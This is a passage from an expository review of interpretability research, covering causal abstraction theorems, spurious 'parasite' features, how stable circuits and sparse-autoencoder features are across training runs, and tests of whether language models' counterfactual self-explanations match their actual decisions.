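In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task. The main assumptions are that each layer's activity still identifies the input, that it can produce every possible output, and that the algorithm can fit into the network. The result holds because a complicated enough map can do the algorithm's work itself, by using the activity to identify both inputs, in effect looking up what the algorithm would answer after the swap, and choosing activity that produces that answer.

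In experiments, nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy on sentences like the one about Anna and Ben even in Pythia models with random weights, which could not do the task. A linear map came close to perfect accuracy only in a fully trained model, and its accuracy rose during training roughly in step with the model's performance. This suggests that linear maps reveal something about what the model has learned, although Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify that inference.

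They also found that a map trained on sentences with one set of names worked poorly on sentences with other names. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) bases its reply to the theorem on this kind of generalisation. It accepts that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that some map can match to it, but argues that a good explanation should also predict what the network does with new inputs. If a child or a network uses a general rule to judge whether pairs of shapes and faces match, the same explanation should work for pairs of arrows. A map that has memorised its training examples will probably fail this test, but more than one algorithm could still pass it.

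Restricting the map to linear functions does not solve the problem either. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, trained maps on a Pythia model to make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural, a rule that English doesn't have. The model's activity contains one direction that separates male from female subjects and another that makes a plural verb more likely. A linear map can join them, so that swapping in "woman" for "man" makes "are" more likely than "is". The intervention has this effect even though the model does not normally connect gender with verb number.

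The same thing happened with a more plausible rule. Researchers had suggested that language models add two-digit numbers using an internal variable that records whether to carry a one. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found a feature in Llama 3.1 8B's internal activity that matched this variable, and swapping its value could change the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81, as the algorithm predicts. But when they removed the feature, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random parts of the activity of the same size left accuracy at 99.1% on average. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't use the feature, but not proof, because backup components might have compensated for its removal.

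The maps in these experiments were slightly more flexible than the rotations researchers usually use, and the rotations worked less well. But Sutter, Yao and colleagues proved that rotations can also produce such false matches under stricter conditions.

### Do the same circuits recur in other networks?

Two networks can make the same decision on every input and still work differently inside. Suppose network A computes f from two units, one holding income and the other holding savings. In network B, the first unit holds income plus savings, the second holds income minus savings, and the output uses only the first. Both networks give every applicant the same score, so all their counterfactual explanations agree. But setting the second unit to zero at (5, 2) lowers the score from 7 to 5 in network A and changes nothing in network B.

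Srinivas's *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals* argues from this kind of freedom that internal features are inherently arbitrary. Training rewards a network only for its outputs, and a reversible recoding of its internal activity can make that activity unintelligible without changing what the network does. Srinivas sees the same problem in explanations based on slopes, because slopes can differ between models with the same predictions. The paper proposes adding constraints during training, such as smoothness, to make the internal structure less arbitrary.

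*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) draws the parallel with the Rashomon set, arguing that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of the set. It proposes fixing a library of concepts before training and making every model compute its output from them.

Srinivas's argument shows what training can produce, but not what it usually produces. Networks that learn the same task might still develop similar internal structures, and there is some evidence that they do. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compared four small language models trained from different seeds and found very similar large-scale structure. The researchers also found differences but did not identify their source.

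*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) tracked circuits in Pythia models of different sizes as they trained. For sentences like the one about Anna and Ben, individual components changed while the overall algorithm stayed the same. Circuits in larger models were more stable, though their components could still shift considerably late in training. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, the study compared whole attention heads, not the connections between them, so it could have missed finer differences.

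Other reports of stability concern repeated searches for circuits in a single trained network. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) repeated its search with three seeds and different data, and the circuits overlapped by 0.8 to 1. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) ran five searches in a protein model. Of the 180 attention heads found in any circuit, 149 appeared in at least four, compared with 3,394 of 9,461 neurons. These results show that a search is repeatable, but another training run could still produce a network with a different circuit.

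The same distinction matters for sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity down into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on one layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the autoencoder's random seed. With about 131,000 features, only 30% were shared across seeds. The language model had not changed, so this variation came entirely from the autoencoders. Shorter lists can be more stable. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 91.8% of features in a 512-feature list had a match under another seed, compared with 54.5% in a 32,768-feature list.

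The features that do not recur may matter less. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that stable features carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the network's activity and predict its output. Unstable features often describe the same small region of the activity in different ways. *PhysSAE* (2026) reports a similar contrast in networks that solve physics equations. The features depended heavily on the tool's seed, but a measure of how concentrated the causal effects were remained stable when the researchers retrained the networks themselves.

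### When language models explain their own decisions

A user can also ask a language model for a counterfactual explanation. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested whether these explanations are true. They adopt the standards of Wachter and colleagues, so the researchers themselves draw the parallel with ordinary counterfactual explanations.

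The researchers asked seven language models to predict whether a person's income exceeded $50,000, whether a house cost more than $1.5 million, and whether a patient had heart disease. Each task had only two to four features, and the researchers collected each model's prediction for every combination of values, between 1,600 and 1,936 per task, so they knew exactly where its predictions changed. They then asked the model how an input would have to differ to change its prediction, and checked the answer in a fresh conversation.

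Without further instructions, the models usually gave counterfactuals that were valid but changed the input more than necessary. Those from OpenAI's o3 were always valid, but on house prices they exceeded the minimum distance by an average of 42% of the largest possible distance. When o3 had to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, it chose the largest house in the data 46% of the time. Such an answer is true of the model's decisions but gives a user hardly any information about them.

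When the researchers asked for the smallest sufficient change, the models usually changed too little. On the income task, average validity fell from 97% to 36%. Across all models and tasks, the share of answers that exactly matched the nearest counterfactual rose from 2.9% to 14.9%, and no model exceeded 32% on any task.

Mayne and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations. Rewording the prediction question 50 times moved the decision boundary of Llama 3.3 70B only slightly, and 91.4% of its invalid counterfactuals failed under every wording. The models trained to reason step by step identified the nearest of four points at least 98% of the time, so they could measure distance. But in 30 reasoning records from one model, the researchers found no attempt to predict its own decision. Explicitly telling the model to do so raised the share of its counterfactuals that were valid only from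 21.4% to 23.3%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better, although more capable models had no clear advantage in this test.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) extends such tests to ordinary text. It measures validity and closeness, and also whether the changes affect the words that human annotators marked as evidence for the answer. Editing an irrelevant word could change a model's decision, and that counterfactual would reveal a flaw in the model even though people would find it unconvincing.

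*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses a less demanding test. A second model sees a question and the first model's answer, and predicts how the first model would answer similar questions. The value of an explanation is

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

By this measure, language models' explanations of themselves help predict their behaviour. This is compatible with Mayne and colleagues' results, because an explanation can identify a feature that matters without locating where the decision changes. A doctor who learns that a model relies on blood pressure can predict its answers somewhat better, but should still run the model again before trusting its claim that a reading of 110 would have changed the diagnosis.
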